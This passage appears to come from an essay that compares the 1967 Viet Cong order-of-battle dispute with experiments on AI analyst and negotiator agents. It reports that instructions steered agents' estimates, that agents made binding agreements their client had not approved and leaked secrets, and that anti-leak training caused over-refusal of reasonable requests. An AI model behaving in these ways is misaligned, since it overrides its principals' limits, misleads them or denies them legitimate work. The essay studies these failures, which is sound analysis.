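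Recording early estimates takes little computing time, but first estimates are often bad. Adams's first calculation, for example, suggested that the Viet Cong were about to collapse. Analysts who expect their first figure to be published may hedge it or become reluctant to correct it.

Fixed definitions would have had more effect. If the agencies had agreed in February to keep the militia in the total, MACV's September figure would have been 418,000. To get back to 300,000, the command would have had to remove 118,000 people from other categories. That is almost as many as its entire count of regular forces, so someone would almost certainly have noticed.

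It could still have made smaller cuts, and Hawkins's subordinates testified that it did. Fixed definitions did not stop steering in the experiments either. Bertran and colleagues told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, but the share of runs that supported the hypothesis still differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most skeptical and the most confirmation-seeking instructions. Miao and colleagues also fixed the quantity in advance and found that opposing beliefs still produced a gap.

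Fixed definitions can preserve mistakes too. MACV's order of battle had no line for the Assault Youths, and a strict freeze would have kept them out. The agencies could instead allow a new definition, provided they also published the total under the old one for a year or two. That would mean more work and longer tables, but readers could see whether the enemy or the method had changed.

Another remedy is to use a negotiator who can discuss wording and carry new evidence back to the analysts but cannot alter the estimate, including its figures. Liu tried something similar with one model by adding a program that blocked binding steps the client had not approved. The program removed nearly all the unauthorized agreements but did not significantly raise the rate of faithful outcomes, partly because the agent could still reveal secrets in its messages.

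A guard of this kind would not have stopped the Saigon bargain, because Carver asked Helms for approval and Helms accepted the deal. The rule would have changed the text only if it had also bound Helms, which would have given the analysts control of the number. That would have overturned Sherman Kent's first principle, that the estimate belongs to the Director. It would also have left nobody able to overrule a stubborn analyst who was wrong.

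Firmness has drawbacks in AI agents as well. Li and Shi found that the methods they used to stop models from giving away a principal's secrets also made the models refuse more of the principal's reasonable requests. Agents that refuse too readily might never finish a joint estimate.

A rule that the conclusions must state any large disagreement is the only one of these remedies certain to have changed what readers saw. Suppose the rule applied whenever two recorded estimates differed by more than 25 percent. In August 1967 the Washington draft's total of 431,000 to 491,000 was 45 to 65 percent above the 298,000 that MACV's delegation offered, so the conclusions would have had to give both. Allen would then have had no grounds for his complaint that the CIA seemed to have backed down completely.

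The agencies would then have faced the leak and the headlines that Komer feared. Officials could also have picked whichever number suited them. Johnson already discounted much of the CIA's pessimism and might have gone on quoting MACV.

A rule like this could also produce estimates that are too divided to use. If an estimate gives two figures for each of five disputed quantities, it describes 32 possible combinations. AI analysts could make this much worse, because an operator can always run a few more, and even neutral runs of the same agent disagree. The drafters would need to separate real disputes from random variation, then say which figure they find more convincing and why. An officer deciding how many troops to send next month needs a number to plan with, and he will choose one himself if the drafters do not recommend one.
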